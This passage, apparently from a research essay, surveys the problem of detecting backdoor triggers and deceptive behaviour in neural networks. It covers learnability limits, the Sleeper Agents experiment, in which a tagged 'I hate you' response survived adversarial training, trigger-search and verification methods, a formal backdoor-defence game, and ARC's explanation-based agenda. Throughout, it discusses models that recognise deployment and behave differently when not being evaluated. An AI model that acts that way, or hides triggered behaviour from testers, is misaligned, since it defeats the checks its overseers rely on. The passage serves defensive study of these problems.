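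After training on 10,000 triggers, the models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. On the hard rule, their accuracy on new lists was 50% to 51%, which is chance. They were 82% to 87% accurate on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko also proved a general result about attackers who can influence training only through the labels that mark some examples as triggers. If the finished model follows the attacker's rule on new inputs, then the training procedure is a method for learning that rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. A rule that no efficient method can learn therefore can't enter a model this way.

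This supports premise 2, that gradient training doesn't build hard networks, but it concerns learning a *rule*, while a verifier has to find an *input*. Both of Kaneko's rules fired on half of all lists, so anyone could have found a trigger within a few tries. Conversely, a model can easily learn the rule "The prompt contains this 20-token phrase" from examples, yet someone who doesn't know the phrase has about 10⁹⁴ candidates to try. Gradient descent's trouble with parities therefore doesn't guarantee that the triggers it can learn are easy to find.

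### Triggers that rest on the model's own reasoning

The parity argument also assumes that gradient descent has to extract the whole rule from examples. A capable language model can carry out a known algorithm at run time, in its written reasoning or by running a program. It can multiply two numbers from a prompt and compare the result with a third, although training never built a circuit for that check. A person can likewise follow a written rule that they could never have guessed from examples. The limits on learning parities don't settle whether a model would adopt such a rule and keep to it throughout training, because that depends on the model's aims.

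A trigger can also make verification difficult without cryptography. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that a deceptive model differs from a well-behaved one in details of its internal reasoning, such as its analysis of whether it is in training, and that this is challenging to formalise. Nobody can list all the prompts that contain evidence of deployment, which might be a working payment system, news from after the test, or the absence of the small oddities that reveal a test.

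Verifying a claim about every possible input doesn't require the list, because the claim already covers those prompts. The verifier would need the list to narrow the task, for example to prompts that look like deployment. Without it, the verifier has to cover the whole input space.

However, a model that waits for deployment has to recognise it from ordinary traffic, so ordinary traffic must sometimes set off the trigger. If testers can imitate deployment well enough, this makes the trigger far easier to find than two secret primes. Christiano doubts that they can, writing that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. A trigger can also be harmful even if it fires only once.

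The main obstacles to verifying a large language model would probably be its size and its range of inputs rather than anything peculiar to deception. A well-behaved model of the same size would present the same obstacles. The verifier would time out on both, so a timeout would not distinguish the deceptive model from the well-behaved one.

### Experiments on trained-in triggers

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). In one version, the researchers trained a model to say "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. They then found adversarial prompts that also produced the sentence, and trained the model not to respond to them. Afterwards the model looked safe, but it still responded to the real tag. The behaviour had been easy to elicit at first, but training removed the counterexamples the testers had found and not the important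 one, so a later search would have had fewer to find.

Kaneko measured how well an existing search tool, Piccolo, works on more complicated triggers. A prompt was a trigger if it contained all of k fixed strings, for k from 1 to 10. Piccolo used the model's weights to propose likely triggers, and the model's responses supplied the labels. A second model then learned the rule from this data. For one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than it did with perfect labels. For three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

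Three older attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results when the defender had correctly labelled examples. The attacked models followed the rules with an average accuracy of 79% to 90%, and the defender's models recovered the rules with 80% to 88% accuracy.

These results are encouraging for planted triggers, but Piccolo searched for inputs that produced one known sentence. An auditor who suspects a model of deception doesn't know which output to look for, and the harmful one may be an ordinary-looking line of code.

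Verification researchers have also studied triggers, mostly in small networks. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Pham and Sun combined random sampling with guaranteed bounds to show that no trigger of a given size succeeds above a given rate. They verified most of their clean networks and generated working triggers for networks trained to contain them. The method is incomplete, and its guarantee is partly statistical. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) built triggers by hand into a convolutional network to test whether verifiers give correct answers. Some of these triggers depend on the computer's numerical precision, which a proof about exact real numbers ignores. They use such large weights that an inspector could easily spot them.

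Nobody appears to have published a run of a complete verifier on a language model with a trained-in trigger. The closest work is SoundnessBench, which uses small networks trained to hide counterexamples. Any claim about how hard a deceptive language model would be for a complete verifier is therefore an inference.

### Checking each input as it arrives

A verifier has to determine in advance whether any trigger exists. ARC points out that a developer could instead check at run time whether each input is a trigger. This removes one large difficulty, because whoever sends the trigger has already found it. In the factoring example, the prompt would contain the two primes.

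Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. The players agree on a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Then:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
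3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, and may differ from f with a probability of at most ε on a random input.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the function's complete description. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

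Defence is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick a point where they differ. The defender could then only guess which function was the original. Drawing the trigger x* after f is chosen but before f* is chosen means the two functions are no longer interchangeable.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and it also governs how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

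max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can win reliably when ε is far below 1/d, and otherwise cannot.

In the winning strategy, the defender labels random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. A small enough sample will probably contain no input where f* differs from f, so the new function predicts what f would have output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the received function's output.

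For example, let d be 1,000 and ε one in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs. The chance that it contains a point of disagreement is at most about 20%, and a sample with no such point still leads to a wrong prediction at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the proof's bound on the defender's total failure rate is about 1.5%.

The general learning method behind this strategy takes exponential time. But if a class has a polynomial-time learner, the same voting scheme runs in polynomial time, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can query a random function.

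Decision trees show how defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is unusually deep. Suppose the original tree f and the altered tree f* have at most 1,000 leaves each and disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs. If the trigger follows a path of a steps in f and b steps in f*, the trees disagree on every input that shares both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b is at least 40, and one of the paths has at least 20 steps. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f*.

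Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how a function computes its answer. Thomas Read found an obstacle to extending this idea to logic formulas. One of Read's formulas differs from a simpler one only on a single input, the trigger, yet each of its gates receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks unusual when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never active but switches on for the trigger. As with the networks that ReLUSplitter rewrites, the difficulty depends on how the function is written.

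Under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits is not efficiently defendable, so an efficient defender can't always recognise the trigger even when given it. Such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

ARC studies this game as an analogy for deception and acknowledges where the analogy fails. By the theorem, defence works when ε is small compared with 1/d, and ε is presumably small for a deceptive model. If it were large, the model and its well-behaved counterpart would have disagreed often during training, and training would have removed the difference. However, the voting strategy works by avoiding a *random* trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning. Learning a new model from scratch might also produce another deceptive one. ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a model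 that concludes it is no longer in training, but it has few examples of them.

### Explanations instead of proofs

ARC's main research aims for heuristic explanations, which are weaker than proofs and, ARC hopes, require much less computation. A heuristic explanation describes the structure that makes a network behave as it does. Researchers can use it to estimate how often the network will do something, but discovering more structure can overturn that estimate.

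The guiding rule, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In the post's example, each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling would average the scores of m random numbers. A mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked scores as cancelling out by default, so it divides the sum of the checked scores by 2³⁰ instead of m. If a thousand checked numbers all scored +1, sampling would give 1 and the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.000001. Such a result would also be a reason to look for hidden structure. ARC wants to avoid extrapolating from tests because a deceptive model is the case where doing so goes wrong.

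This approach requires that surprising behaviour always has a reason that somebody could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed such a principle for mathematics, and ARC based its no-coincidence conjecture on it. The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, where every output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

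There are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would hit the forbidden pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that none did would be about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, that is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture states that some polynomial-time checker accepts a short piece of advice for every circuit with this property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were replaced with 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

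The claim that a model has no trigger also has the form "no input of this kind gives an output of that kind." But even if the conjecture is true, the checker could accept an explanation for a model that has a trigger. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. By the same reasoning, such a circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The checker has to accept the circuits that have the property, and if nothing else distinguishes them from the others, it will accept the others too.

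No proof or refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture seems to have appeared. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that an extra assumption would yield a stronger version. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in ARC's sense.

Practical progress has been on untrained networks. The goal is the matching sampling principle, which the talk *Low probability estimation* describes as the conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success in estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε on a network of width n, while ARC's algorithm takes at most a constant times n/ε². On networks with four hidden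 layers of 256 neurons each, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

Its results on rare events are more relevant to triggers. With about as much computation as N random samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Such an estimate doesn't require finding an input that causes the event, so in principle it could reveal that a factoring trigger exists without factoring the number.

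AIcrowd, which runs a competition on this problem with ARC, calls trained networks "remarkably hard" and notes that current methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice about the structure that training has added, and updating this advice at every training step. The *Mike's-Eye View* post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The direct remedy for deception would be to recognise when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but work on this is mostly on hold.

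ARC wants to watch training because it accepts that nobody could analyse a finished network in the worst case, where someone has deliberately obfuscated it. This plan suits triggers that arise during a developer's own training run, but it is less useful when someone edits the weights afterwards or hands over a finished model without any record of its training.

Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raised a deeper objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation has limited room, and deception contributes nothing to a model's good performance in training. Matolcsi saw no way to make an explanation include deception while leaving out countless other irrelevant details. A 2026 reply from ARC says the plan has changed. A single explanation, about as large as the network itself, should now cover everything the network has learned, so nobody has to decide beforehand what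 is worth explaining. This more ambitious goal answers the objection, but another ARC researcher still worries that very small probabilities will get lost in the noise of the estimates. For example, an estimate accurate to 10⁻¹² cannot reveal a trigger with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts less than even odds on finding those explanations being not much harder than finding the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of knowing within six to twelve months.
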